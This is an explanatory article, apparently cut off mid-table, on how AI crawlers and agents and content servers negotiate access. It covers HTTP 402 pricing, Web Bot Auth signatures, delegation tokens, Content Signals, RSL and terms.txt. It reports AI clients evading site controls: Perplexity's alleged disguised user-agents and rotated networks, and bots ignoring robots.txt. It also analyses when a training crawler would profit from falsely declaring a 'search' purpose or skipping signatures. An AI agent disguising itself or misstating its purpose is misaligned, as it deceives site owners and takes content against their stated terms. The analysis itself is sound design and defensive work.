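# Machine-to-machine negotiation of access terms between AI agents and content servers

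## Why websites and AI agents now need to agree on access

In machine-to-machine negotiation of access terms, a program that requests a web page and a program that controls it settle whether the page will be delivered and on what conditions. The requesting program may be a crawler, which automatically fetches many pages to train an AI model or build a search index, or an agent, which usually runs on a language model and requests content for a company or a person. The program that controls the page is the content server, which is either the website itself or a network service in front of it. Access terms specify who may fetch the page, for what purpose, at what price, and how it may be used later.

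One small purchase serves as the example throughout. Someone asks an AI assistant why the city council voted down a new tram line. The assistant's agent finds the story on a local news site and requests the article, and the content server replies that agents pay one cent for it. The person who asked is the agent's principal, the party it acts for. The company that runs the assistant is the operator. Neither is watching when the price arrives, so the software has to accept or decline it. The price is realistic. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a file in which sites publish terms for machines, and its sample file charges agents one cent per request in a site's premium section while refusing training crawlers there at any price.

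### What travels between the two programs

Clients and servers exchange web pages using HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol. The client sends a request with a method (GET, for reading), an address and headers, which are short named fields that describe the request. The User-Agent header contains the name the client gives itself, which can be any name. The Referer header, a misspelling kept from the early standard, identifies the page where a visitor clicked a link. The server returns a three-digit status code, its own headers and, if the request succeeds, the article. Code 200 means success, 403 means refusal and 404 means the page doesn't exist. Code 402, "Payment Required", was almost unused for decades, but content servers now return it with a price.

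Many sites sit behind a content delivery network, a company whose machines in many cities keep copies of pages close to readers, absorb attacks and filter traffic. Every request reaches those machines first, so the network can turn a client away or charge it without any change to the site's own server. The most important network here is Cloudflare. More than 20 percent of the web sits behind it, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Cloudflare employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. The program that quotes one cent for the tram story may therefore belong to Cloudflare rather than the newspaper.

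A public-key signature lets a server identify a client that has never contacted it before. The client's operator generates two linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). Software combines the private key with the text of a request to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. As Chowdhury points out, a signature on a declared purpose proves who declared it, but not whether the declaration is honest.

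Robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on a website, is the oldest way for site operators to tell crawlers what they may fetch. According to Google's Illyes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a webmaster named Martijn Koster devised it in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site. It remained an informal convention until the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published it as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022). A typical entry names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and lists the paths it should not fetch. The standard supports little else. It has no way to state a price or a license, or to permit indexing while forbidding training, unless the crawler's operator runs a separately named crawler for each of those two uses. The file also doesn't block access, so a crawler that ignores it still receives the page.

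Some site owners use robots.txt to set different terms for different uses of their content. *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), from the search-tool vendor SEOmator, cites a Cloudflare scan of 4,367 robots.txt files from leading domains in late October 2026. The scan found that 639 files disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and 363 explicitly allowed it, while 292 disallowed OpenAI's separate search crawler and 332 explicitly allowed it. Owners can make this distinction only because OpenAI gave the two crawlers different names.

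### The old exchange and its decline

For about two decades, websites had little reason to ask for more than robots.txt offered. Search engines copied their pages and sent back readers, who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. No contract recorded this exchange. An AI system that answers a user's question directly also copies the page, but it often sends no readers back to the site.

*The crawl before the fall… of referrals* (Belson and Rhea, July 2025) introduced the crawl-to-refer ratio, which Cloudflare uses to measure the imbalance. It divides the number of requests for HTML pages from all of one company's crawlers and agents by the number of requests for HTML pages whose Referer header names one of that company's sites. A ratio of 100 means the company fetched a hundred pages for each visitor it sent. SEOmator pulled the following figures from Cloudflare Radar, Cloudflare's public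 data service; the October figures cover the first 30 days of the month.

| Operator | January 2026 | May 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 111 | 138 | 295 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 1,065 | 255 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 12,873 | 1,913 | 484 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 22 | 50 | 29,943 | no referrals counted |

In October, Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic fetched between about 130 and 1,100 times as many pages per visitor sent to a website as Google did. The trend differs by company. Perplexity's crawler rose from 0.18 percent of AI-bot requests in June to 2.57 percent in October, and its referrals did not keep up. Anthropic's ratio of pages fetched to visitors sent fell almost a hundredfold over the year. SEOmator attributes the drop to visitors who now arrive through links Claude cites, and denies that lighter crawling explains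 it. That denial is probably too strong for the later months, since the same report shows ClaudeBot's share of all crawler traffic falling from 19.5 percent in July to 11.8 percent in October.

Cloudflare's figures for Google complicate the usual account of declining referrals. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in May 2025 that Google crawled fifteen pages for each visitor it sent, up from two a decade earlier. Yet Cloudflare's Radar data put the ratio at 5.4 that July, and PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio* notes that Cloudflare has never reconciled the two figures. Better evidence comes from a Pew Research Center study, cited by Chowdhury, that recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 percent when none did. They clicked a source inside the summary in 1 percent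 of visits with a summary. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and the questions that prompt a summary may well need fewer clicks anyway.

The ratios also depend heavily on the period they cover. Search Engine Journal collected seven published figures for Anthropic, all attributed to Cloudflare, that ran from 70,900 down to 2,237 within about 13 months. Two were for the same month and differed by a factor of 17. In one week of June 2025, Mistral sent ten visitors for every page it crawled, but Radar has counted none since August 2026. Pooling a company's clients makes the ratios harder to interpret, because it combines training crawlers, which cannot send visitors, with agents whose answers include links.

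Missing referrals are the worse problem. Belson and Rhea said at the launch that clicks from Claude's native app carry no Referer header, and that they believed the same was true of other companies' apps. They said the ratios may therefore overstate the imbalance by an unknown amount. On its own website, SEOmator could identify visitors from ChatGPT by a tag in the link as well as by the header. In the week of September 13, it counted 274 tagged visits, 149 of them with the header. In the week of October 18, it counted 601, but only 3 had the header. Over roughly the same weeks, OpenAI's weekly ratio on Radar rose from 361 to 1,995. Data from one website is not conclusive, but the jump in OpenAI's ratio looks mostly like a change in what browsers report.

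Cloudflare has a commercial interest in how its traffic data is read. The summary of its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching its sites is automated, and also says that the company offers tools to charge for access. Most automated traffic does not come from AI bots, at least in the October breakdown that SEOmator took from Radar. AI bots made 6.3 percent of requests, crawlers that serve both search and AI made 4.0 percent, other bots made 54.6 percent, and people made 35.0 percent. None of this makes the crawl-to-referral ratios wrong. A gap of two orders of magnitude between Google and the AI companies would remain even if referrals were heavily undercounted, but a ranking of the AI companies against each other might not hold.

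A site that no longer gets readers in return for its content can block AI crawlers, but blocking can also reduce its traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton, whose work PPC Land summarizes, estimated in April 2026 that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 percent of weekly traffic within six weeks, mainly because their names stopped appearing in AI answers. An earlier version of the study had put the loss at 23 percent of monthly visits for large publishers, so the size of the loss is unsettled. If blocking reduces traffic and free access earns little, a site has reason to want terms in between, and those terms have to depend on who is requesting access.

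### Four kinds of client

Chowdhury distinguishes two kinds of crawler and two kinds of agent. A training crawler fetches pages to build a model, while a search crawler fetches them to build an index that refers readers to those pages. A "service-operated" agent fetches a page when a service needs it, for instance when an answer engine looks for a source. A "user-delegated" agent fetches pages for one identifiable person and should inherit that person's rights, such as a paid subscription, without revealing the person's name to the site.

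A newspaper may set different terms for different agents, even though it sends each of them the same tram story. It may let a search crawler in free because it expects readers later, whereas a training crawler wants the text once and will never send anyone. One cent is a plausible charge for an assistant that fetches the article for anyone who asks. If the person asking already subscribes and the assistant can prove it, the price should be zero, and an assistant that pays the cent anyway wastes that person's money.

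Cloudflare uses a coarser scheme, which Lee and Becker describe in *Your site, your rules*. It sorts AI traffic into Search, Agent and Training. The Agent category includes both programs that fetch pages for a chatbot and programs that drive a user's browser, so a site that sets its rules by these categories cannot tell a subscriber's agent from anyone else's. In Radar's October figures, 43.8 percent of AI-bot requests had training as their declared purpose, 11.6 percent were for search (up from 2.6 percent in January) and 3.9 percent were fetches that a user triggered. Purchases like the one-cent article are still a small part of the traffic.

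Another 39.2 percent came from mixed-purpose crawlers, which fit none of the four kinds cleanly. The most important is Googlebot, which feeds both Google's search index and its AI products. Google supplies around 90 percent of the referrals Cloudflare counts. In July 2026 Lee and Becker announced that from September 15 any customer who blocked training would also block such crawlers, but Cloudflare dropped the plan before it took effect. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) describes the replacement, in which mixed crawlers keep their access for search and the site's objection to training goes out as a request, which Google and Apple honor. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Bing plans to follow in early 2027 and that 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training.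 Few sites can do without Googlebot, so threatening to block it would have hurt them more than Google.

### Four grades of negotiation

People use "negotiation" for nearly any exchange that involves terms, which hides large differences in what each side can do. Grading these exchanges by how much the client can influence the outcome helps show those differences.

The lowest grade of negotiation is a one-sided declaration, in which the site states its wishes and the client complies or does not. Robots.txt is one example, and so is the line Cloudflare now adds to many such files, which permits search and forbids training. A message that invites a deal is still a declaration if no program can act on it. *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots* (Allen, Kini and Whiteside, August 2025) describes a feature that lets paying Cloudflare customers attach a note to a 402 response,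 such as an email address for licensing. By then, Cloudflare's customers were sending over a billion 402 responses a day. That figure counts refusals and doesn't show how many led to a sale.

A posted price gives the client a choice, but only between accepting and refusing. The news site's one cent is a posted price. Pay Per Crawl, which Cloudflare opened as a private trial in July 2025, also works this way. The owner sets one flat price per request for the whole site, then chooses whether to allow, charge or block each crawler. Chowdhury describes his exchange as negotiation over HTTP 402, but a client that receives his 402 response can only pay the stated price or leave, not propose another.

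In the next grade, the client also states a price ceiling, the most it says it will pay or is permitted to pay. Software compares this ceiling *c* with the posted price *p*. If *p* is no higher than *c*, the sale goes through at *p*; otherwise there is no sale. An agent with a ceiling of two cents gets the tram story for one cent, while an agent with a ceiling of half a cent gets nothing, even if the newspaper would have preferred half a cent to no sale. The comparison takes a single step and needs no language model, which suits purchases this small, but it misses some worthwhile trades.

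Bargaining, the highest grade, is meant to recover those trades by letting both sides change the terms through offers and counteroffers. Suppose the newspaper would accept anything above 0.2 cents and the agent may spend up to 0.5. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, but the two programs have to find one without access to each other's limit. They could also bargain over volume or use, with a lower rate for a thousand articles or for a promise to quote only an excerpt. Each round adds another request and some delay, and if a language model composes the offers, the computing may well cost more than the fraction of a cent at stake.

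Deployed content systems mostly stay within the first three grades. Where bargaining over content occurs, people do it. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023 and describe licensing as still largely bespoke. Experiments in which language-model agents haggle mostly concern other goods, priced high enough that the cost of a few extra rounds is negligible.

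## Identifying the agent and its declared purpose

A newspaper that wants to charge a training crawler, admit a search crawler and recognize a subscriber's agent needs to know which operator sent the request, whom the agent acts for, and what the agent will do with the article. A signature can identify the operator, and a token from a third party can show, at least in part, whom the agent acts for. The server mostly has to rely on the client's own statement of how the article will be used. Sites use this information to choose between free access, a posted price and a refusal, and none of the identification systems involves bargaining.

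### How Web Bot Auth works

Sites have long recognized crawlers by their User-Agent name or IP address. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain that neither is enough, because anyone can copy a name and addresses often belong to a cloud company that rents them to many customers. Agreeing on a password with each website is impractical for an operator beyond a few partners. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, propose public-key signatures instead, in a draft standard known as Web Bot Auth.

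Suppose the company behind the AI assistant owns the domain assistant.example. It first publishes its public keys in a key directory, a small file at a fixed address on that domain. Each key has an identifier that anyone can compute from the key.

When the agent requests the tram story, it adds three headers. Signature-Agent names assistant.example, where the newspaper's server can find the keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with the signing time, expiry time and key identifier. Signature holds the signature itself, which must cover the Signature-Agent entry and either the newspaper's hostname or the full address of the page.

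If a signature covers only the hostname, anyone who obtains the three headers can reuse them for every page on the newspaper's site until the signature expires, and the newspaper will attribute all of those requests to assistant.example. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. They also advise agents to cover the method and the path, so that a stolen signature works for only one article, but the standard doesn't require this. Chowdhury's terms.txt requires the signature to cover both and to expire within five minutes.

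Someone could still resend the identical request within those five minutes. To prevent this, the client includes a nonce, a random value it uses only once, and the server records each nonce and rejects any it has seen before. This is hard for a content delivery network, because machines in many cities would have to share one record. In an August version of the draft, Meunier and Major told agents to include a nonce, preferably 64 random bytes, but let each site decide how strictly to check it. The September version drops that instruction and refers to the general standard for signed HTTP messages. A server that checks nonces can still accept a repeated request. Chowdhury's first prototype let two identical requests through if both arrived while the server was still fetching the key, so he now has the server reserve the nonce before it fetches anything.

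To verify the request, the newspaper's server fetches the directory from assistant.example, unless it already has a recent copy. It picks the key with the matching identifier, then checks the signature and the expiry time. It has to look up stored keys by both identifier and domain. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key on its own domain, gets the server to store it, and then signs a request that names assistant.example. A server that searches its stored keys by identifier alone will find the fraudster's key, accept the signature and attribute the fraudster's activity to assistant.example. Assistant.example can't detect this, because the server never fetches its directory.

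Verification has three possible outcomes: verified, invalid and unverified. A request is unverified when, for example, the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to handle unverified requests like any other unidentified traffic. The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can delete the key from its directory, but other servers may accept it until their stored copies expire, which takes up to a day with the draft's example settings.

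Checking an operator's identity takes little computing time. In Chowdhury's tests on a single processor core, the check added 0.20 milliseconds to a request, and rejecting a forged signature took about as long. The core could handle about 3,000 signed requests per second, down from 15,900 without checks. He ran client and server on the same machine, so the figures exclude network delays, including the time to fetch a directory from another continent.

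A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at assistant.example signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the site should let it in. An operator with a bad record can abandon its domain and start again under a new one. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognize them.

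### Standing at the IETF and early use

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) approved a working group for it on October 23, 2025, and the milestones in IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025) set April 30, 2026 as the group's deadline for sending an authentication specification to the committee that approves standards. According to the slides *WebBotAuth Charter*, the first meeting revealed no clear view of the group's scope. The group missed the deadline. It adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on September 1, 2026, according to the document history of IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). That version expires on March 5, 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

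Companies have started using the protocol anyway. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl combines its 402 responses with Web Bot Auth, as Allen and colleagues describe. Around October 12, 2026, Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, and its Meta-WebIndexer crawler, without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bot-detection company DataDome noticed the signatures and found them on only a few requests. While signatures are this rare, a server cannot tell from a missing one whether the sender is a person, an honest crawler that has not adopted the protocol or a scraper in disguise.

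### For whom the agent acts

The newspaper cannot tell from assistant.example's signature whether the person asking about the tram line is a subscriber. The charter in IETF's *Web Bot Auth* deliberately excludes authenticating end users, and Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person across the web.

The gap also causes sites problems unrelated to subscriptions. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server. If one user of a popular agent abuses a site, the site may have to block everyone who uses that agent. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare now offers a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without affecting the others. This stable account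 label helps with abuse, but it doesn't show that the account's owner has paid for a subscription.

Chowdhury's delegation token is meant to show that an agent's operator may act for a particular reader. The reader's identity provider, which handles the reader's login, issues the token before the agent makes its request. The token contains a pseudonym for the reader, the name of the operator that may use it, the site it is for, a scope such as "read:premium", and an expiry time. The agent sends the token with its request and signs both. A newspaper's server, for example, checks that the token is genuine, that the operator named in it signed the request, and that the scope covers the article. If all three checks pass, the server delivers the article without charging the one-cent fee.

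The token names an operator, so a thief who works for another operator can't use it. The provider also gives each site a different, or "pairwise", pseudonym, so two newspapers can't compare records and discover that they share a reader.

The token is also supposed to hide the subscriber's name from the newspaper, but it probably can't guarantee this for an ordinary subscription. Someone has to tell the identity provider that the reader has paid. If the newspaper does this, it already has the reader's name and card details, and could link them to the pseudonym when it confirms the subscription. The promise of privacy is more credible when a third party sells the subscription, such as a library or a service that bundles many papers. Even then, the newspaper can see everything each pseudonym reads, and a long reading history may identify a person. The identity provider also learns which newspapers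 its users read.

Identification is harder still with longer chains, such as when an agent directs a browser that another company runs in the cloud instead of fetching pages itself. Meunier and Major give an example in which Alice's agent signs a request, and the remote browser adds its own signature covering the agent's. The server can then confirm that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent authorized the browser to act for it, much less that Alice did. If the browser company orders something Alice did not want, the two signatures won't show who exceeded their instructions.

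No standard format for such tokens exists yet. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a later document, while the IETF's group for OAuth, the protocol behind many "log in with" buttons, plans to develop delegation for agents that work on behalf of users. Cloudflare has announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take its own ideas to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that it has not named the members. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, calls identifying agents a recurring theme of the IETF's San Francisco meeting and points out that engineers have worked on authentication and delegation for decades. The technical parts of a delegation token are familiar, but identity providers, operators and sites have not yet agreed to issue and accept one.

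### What a declared purpose is worth

An operator can declare its purpose once for a whole crawler or separately for each request. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) takes the first approach, with a public card on which an operator lists its identity, its purpose and how many requests sites should expect. In terms.txt, each request carries a signed header that states the purpose. The signature prevents an intermediary from changing "training" to "search" and the operator from later denying what it declared, but the declaration may still be false.

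Chowdhury's sample file creates an obvious temptation. For ordinary articles it lets search crawlers in free and charges training crawlers $0.002 per request. A training crawler that declares "search" therefore saves $0.002 on every page. Let *s* be its total saving, *q* the probability that someone detects the lie, and *V* the value of the standing that the operator would then lose, such as its access to other sites. An operator that cares only about money will lie when

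*s* > *q* × *V*.

Lying saves the operator $2,000 on a million pages. If the operator's standing is worth $50,000, lying is profitable as long as the probability of detection is below 2,000 / 50,000, or 4 percent. On ten million pages the saving is $20,000, so the probability of detection must exceed 40 percent to deter lying. Above 25 million pages the saving exceeds the value of the standing, and even certain detection would not be enough. These figures assume that the crawler would otherwise have paid. If the text was worth less to the operator than the price, the operator gains only what the text was worth.

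Lies about purpose are hard to detect because training happens inside the operator's own systems. Chowdhury suggests that sites look for indirect evidence, such as a supposed search crawler that never sends a visitor. But many real visits arrive without a Referer header, so an honest search engine can look dishonest. A site that acts on weaker evidence will catch more lies but also punish more honest crawlers. Some misuse involves no lie at the time of the request, as when an operator fetches the tram story for its search index and decides a year later to train a model on the stored copy. Chowdhury leaves this to contract, since no protocol can control a page after delivery.

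Someone also has to impose the $50,000 penalty. If each newspaper judges crawlers alone, a crawler caught by one paper loses access only to that paper. The working group's charter excludes tracking the reputation of bots, and the draft includes no way for one site to warn another. Cloudflare can impose a larger penalty by revoking a crawler's Verified status for abusing a site's stated limits on use, which may affect the crawler's access to many sites at once. For now, the deterrent depends mostly on a private company's judgment. A dishonest operator can also limit its loss by starting again under a new domain, so *V* can't be much higher than the cost of building a new reputation.

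Discounts for disclosure may soon make these incentives more important. In *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, Southern (2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted in November 2026 that sites might charge agents less if they explain their visits. If a site gives the same discount for any explanation, agents have no reason to choose a false one, though the site may collect many useless ones. Charging less for some purposes than for others would give agents a reason to misstate their purpose, as with the training crawler that declares "search".

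### Crawlers that do not declare themselves

A client can also avoid the price by declaring nothing. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing this. According to Chowdhury's summary of the finding, Perplexity used undeclared User-Agent names and rotated source networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Cloudflare had set up new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt and then asked Perplexity about the domains. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare then removed the company from its list of verified bots.

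Perplexity replied that its software fetches pages in response to users' questions, which it distinguished from crawling, and that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs remote browsers. The first point has some force. Every fetch in Cloudflare's test followed a question Cloudflare had asked, so the test can't show that Perplexity was secretly copying sites in bulk. But a company that thinks robots.txt doesn't apply to user requests can still make those requests under its own name, and Perplexity's reply gave no good reason for a disguise. If Perplexity and BrowserBase had both signed their requests, Cloudflare could have told their traffic apart more easily.

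Measurements from 2025 suggest that the problem extends well beyond one company. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Duke University researchers varied the robots.txt rules on the university's sites and tracked 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit, which sells publishers a service for charging bots, reported that about 13 percent of AI-bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 percent in the last quarter of 2024. The Duke results carry more weight because TollBit benefits from alarm about scraping, though they come from only one university. The true rate of violations may be higher than either source reports, because bots that pass as human readers are hard to count.

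Web Bot Auth can't force such clients to sign. Chowdhury proposes reserving paid articles and subscriber access for signed requests, so that honest operators get something scrapers can't. His server refuses unsigned requests to protected paths and asks for a signature. Ordinary browsers don't send these signatures either, so a newspaper that adopts the rule needs a separate way to admit human readers, such as a login. Scrapers will try to use it too.

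## Terms a machine can read

Once a news site knows which operator sent a request, it still has to state its terms in a form the operator's software can process. Many sites put their terms on a legal page written for people, and their robots.txt often contradicts it. Chowdhury cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues that compared the two across 14,000 domains. Terms of service restricted the use of 45 percent of C4, a large collection of web text for training models. By April 2024, robots.txt files restricted AI crawlers' access to more than 5 percent of the text in C4 and two similar collections.

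Machine-readable terms can express a preference, grant a license or control access. A preference is a wish, for example that nobody train a model on a story. A license is conditional permission, for example to use the story in an answer if the agent's operator pays a cent. With access control, the server withholds the story until the agent meets the conditions.

Preferences, licenses and access controls differ in what happens to an agent that never reads the terms. If the site has only stated a preference, the agent gets the content but goes against that preference. If the site has only offered a license, the agent gets the content without permission to use it. If the site controls access, the agent gets an error. A site can use these alone or together. For example, robots.txt by itself states a preference, and a plain 403 response controls access without offering a license.

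### Preferences about use

The IETF's AI Preferences working group is drafting a standard way to state preferences about how AI systems use content. One draft defines a vocabulary of uses, such as AI training and search. The other, revised in August 2026, lets a site attach those preferences to its content through robots.txt or an HTTP header. A site could then refuse training without naming any crawler, whereas the current robots.txt standard requires it to list each training crawler by name. If a crawler collects pages for both search and training, the site can refuse only the training if the operator honors a separate name for that use. For example, a site can block Google-Extended to refuse training while Googlebot keeps fetching its pages for search.

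The group's charter excludes enforcement and authentication, as Chowdhury notes. A server couldn't enforce most of these preferences anyway, because it can't see how the content is used later. The drafts also give the client no way to state its purpose in reply. They can improve how a site states its preferences, but another system has to identify the client and refuse it.

Cloudflare already has a similar system in use. In September 2025, it introduced Content Signals, an addition to robots.txt with three fields for search, AI input (using a page to produce an AI answer) and AI training (Cloudflare, 2025). "Yes" allows the use, "no" disallows it, and a missing field expresses no preference. Cloudflare acknowledged at launch that robots.txt may not stop unwanted scraping.

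In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced a test of a fourth field, "use", for how much of the content a client may keep and share. The value "immediate" means that the client may interact with the page but store and reuse nothing. "Reference" allows it to index the page, quote excerpts and link back, and "full" allows it to summarize and reproduce the page. Customers who let Cloudflare manage their robots.txt now have this line in it:

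`Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference`

This line can be hard to interpret, as in the tram story. The assistant isn't training a model, and the line has no AI-input field, so the newspaper has expressed no preference about AI answers. But the assistant will probably answer with a short summary, which Lee and Becker allow only at the "full" level. Read strictly, "reference" therefore rules out that answer. The owner may not have considered either question, since Cloudflare added the new field for every customer with a managed file.

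Lee and Becker also propose a header for clients to send. When a request passes through an intermediary, the header can name the operator behind it and state one of the same three levels of use. The server can compare that level with its own preference, but the operator may be lying. Cloudflare is building a setting that lets customers of its Bot Management product block bots above a chosen level. The setting would control access, but it would depend on Cloudflare's records of how each bot behaves, because Cloudflare can't tell from a request how much of the page the client will reproduce.

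Some operators don't apply robots.txt to agents. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed the language about complying with robots.txt from its documentation for ChatGPT-User, the client that fetches pages when a user asks a question. OpenAI reasoned that a fetch started by a user isn't automated crawling. Two months later, Anthropic committed its equivalent client to following robots.txt. The same line in the newspaper's file may therefore stop Claude's agent but not ChatGPT's. PPC Land also cites TollBit's finding that 15 percent of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed.

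### Really Simple Licensing

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site offer permission on stated conditions. RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) defines a file format in XML, which organizes text into nested, labeled elements. Its editors include employees of Condé Nast, Yahoo, O'Reilly Media and the content delivery network Fastly. Without the outer wrapper that every RSL file needs, the newspaper's terms could look like this:

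```xml
<content url="/news/">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">ai-input</permits>
    <prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits>
    <payment type="crawl">
      <amount currency="USD">0.01</amount>
    </payment>
  </license>
</content>
```

The `content` element specifies the part of the site that the terms cover. The `permits` element allows AI systems to use the pages in answers, and `prohibits` rules out training. The payment type is `crawl`, so the client owes one cent each time it fetches a page. Other payment types include a subscription, a charge each time the content contributes to an AI answer, and attribution, which requires a visible credit and a link instead of money.

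Under the specification's conflict rules, terms for a narrower part of the site override broader ones, and a prohibition overrides a permission of the same scope. These rules don't settle whether a search engine may index the newspaper's pages under the file above. By the definition of `permits`, only the listed uses are allowed, and search isn't listed. But one example in the specification permits only AI uses, for a fee, and is described as still allowing search indexing. The specification labels its examples non-binding, so the definition should prevail, but a search company could reasonably cite the example. The newspaper can avoid the dispute by adding a second `license` element that permits search for free.

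A license can also be limited to certain kinds of user, such as personal or commercial. Under the specification, these labels apply to whoever is responsible for the automated use, not to whoever reads the result. If the newspaper licensed only personal use, a commercial assistant would probably not qualify, even though a private reader asked it about the tram.

Clients may rely on a stored copy of the terms for 30 days unless the file sets a different period. If the newspaper raises its price from one cent to two, an honest agent may still expect to pay one cent for weeks. The newspaper can enforce the new price sooner only if something checks the agent's license when the agent requests a page.

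RSL's Open License Protocol lets software obtain such a license. The newspaper adds the address of a license server to its `content` element. The operator must already have an account with that server, including an identifier and a secret that works like a password. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the newspaper's robots.txt, finds a line that begins with `License:` and fetches the RSL file from the address given there.
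2. It finds the `content` element that covers the tram story and sends a request to the license server. The request includes the operator's credentials, the part of the site it wants and the complete `license` element it is applying for.
3. The license server checks the credentials, compares the request with the newspaper's terms and returns a license token, a string of characters that stands for the license. It also states how long the token lasts, where zero means that it never expires.
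4. The agent requests the story and includes the token in the Authorization header.
5. The newspaper's server checks the token, either by itself or by asking the license server whether the token is active and covers this page. If it does, the server delivers the story.

RSL also allows a license to appear in an HTTP header, in the page, in a news feed or inside a media file. A license inside the page comes too late to control access, because the agent has to download the page to find it.

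The account requirement could bring back the need to arrange a password with every website, which Web Bot Auth avoids. RSL reduces the work by letting one license server act for many publishers. RSL's examples point to a server at the RSL Collective, a joint licensing body. An operator that wants a page from an independent newspaper with its own license server still has to register with that server first.

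RSL supports posted terms, not bargaining. In the second step, the agent sends a complete `license` element, so it could write half a cent where the newspaper wrote one cent. But the license server can only issue a token or return an error, because the protocol has no message for a counteroffer. When the newspaper's server refuses a request, it may include a license written for that request alone, perhaps with a lower price, but the specification has no procedure for negotiating that license. RSL also leaves billing to the license server, so the agent can learn the price and get a token without the protocol handling any payment.

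The token works for whoever presents it, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires or the license server revokes it. The specification recommends combining tokens with Web Bot Auth or another service that identifies the crawler. The token also can't show how the operator will use the story. When the newspaper's server checks a token with the license server, it sends only the token and the page's address. A company with a license for AI answers can present a valid token and train on the text anyway.

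RSL's *Authenticating Web Crawlers*, a guide for websites, says the server should respond with a 401, "Unauthorized", and not a 402 if the agent requests the story without a token. The specification is less clear. It assigns 401 to a missing, invalid or expired token and 402 to a license the client hasn't acquired or a payment it hasn't made. Both codes fit an agent on its first visit, because it has neither a token nor a license. Either way, the response must contain the license or a link to it, and a well-built agent should look for that rather than rely on the code.

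This checking is optional. A site can publish an RSL file without running any of the protocols that issue or verify tokens, and the `License:` line doesn't change which paths robots.txt allows. An agent that ignores the file on such a site gets the tram story with a normal 200 response. RSL controls access only when the newspaper's server, or the network in front of it, refuses requests that lack a token.

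### The terms.txt file and exchange

Chowdhury's terms.txt, published in September 2026, pairs a file of terms with a procedure for enforcing them. The file sets a rule for each combination of path and declared purpose, and a separate rule for unsigned requests. Its purposes are search, agent, AI training, archiving and research. These are most of the rules in his sample file:

| Path | Unsigned request | Search | Agent | AI training |
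|---|---|---|---|---|
| /articles/ | deliver | free | free, with scope read:articles | $0.002 per request |
| /premium/ | ask for a signature | no rule given | $0.01 per request, with scope read:premium | refuse |

The scopes refer to the reader's delegation token. A rule can also limit use to one of the three levels in Cloudflare's Content Signals. The sample sets "reference" for agents on both paths. If Lee and Becker's definitions apply, this would again exclude a summary of the tram story.

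An operator can avoid the training charge in the first row without lying about its crawler's purpose. A training crawler that signs its request and declares its purpose owes $0.002, but if it leaves out the signature, the server treats it like any other anonymous client and delivers the article for free. For ordinary articles, the charge is therefore a license offer that only honest operators will accept. Chowdhury's incentive for signing, access to paid content, gives operators little reason to sign if they want only the free articles. The newspaper could prevent this avoidance by requiring signatures under /articles/ too, if it had a login for human readers.

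The sample's premium row lists a price and a delegation scope together, but a newspaper would normally want either a subscription or a one-cent payment. The header sizes in Chowdhury's tests suggest that his paying agent sent both a token and a payment. If the server requires both, a subscriber's agent pays for an article the reader has already bought, and an agent without a subscriber can't buy the article. The format needs a clear way to show that either one is enough, and Chowdhury acknowledges that terms.txt still needs a standard grammar.

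The exchange has four possible responses. If a signed request meets the terms, the server returns a 200 with the article and a signed receipt, which records the operator, the declared purpose, the path, the terms and the time. The other three codes also appear in RSL, with different meanings:

| Code | RSL | terms.txt |
|---|---|---|
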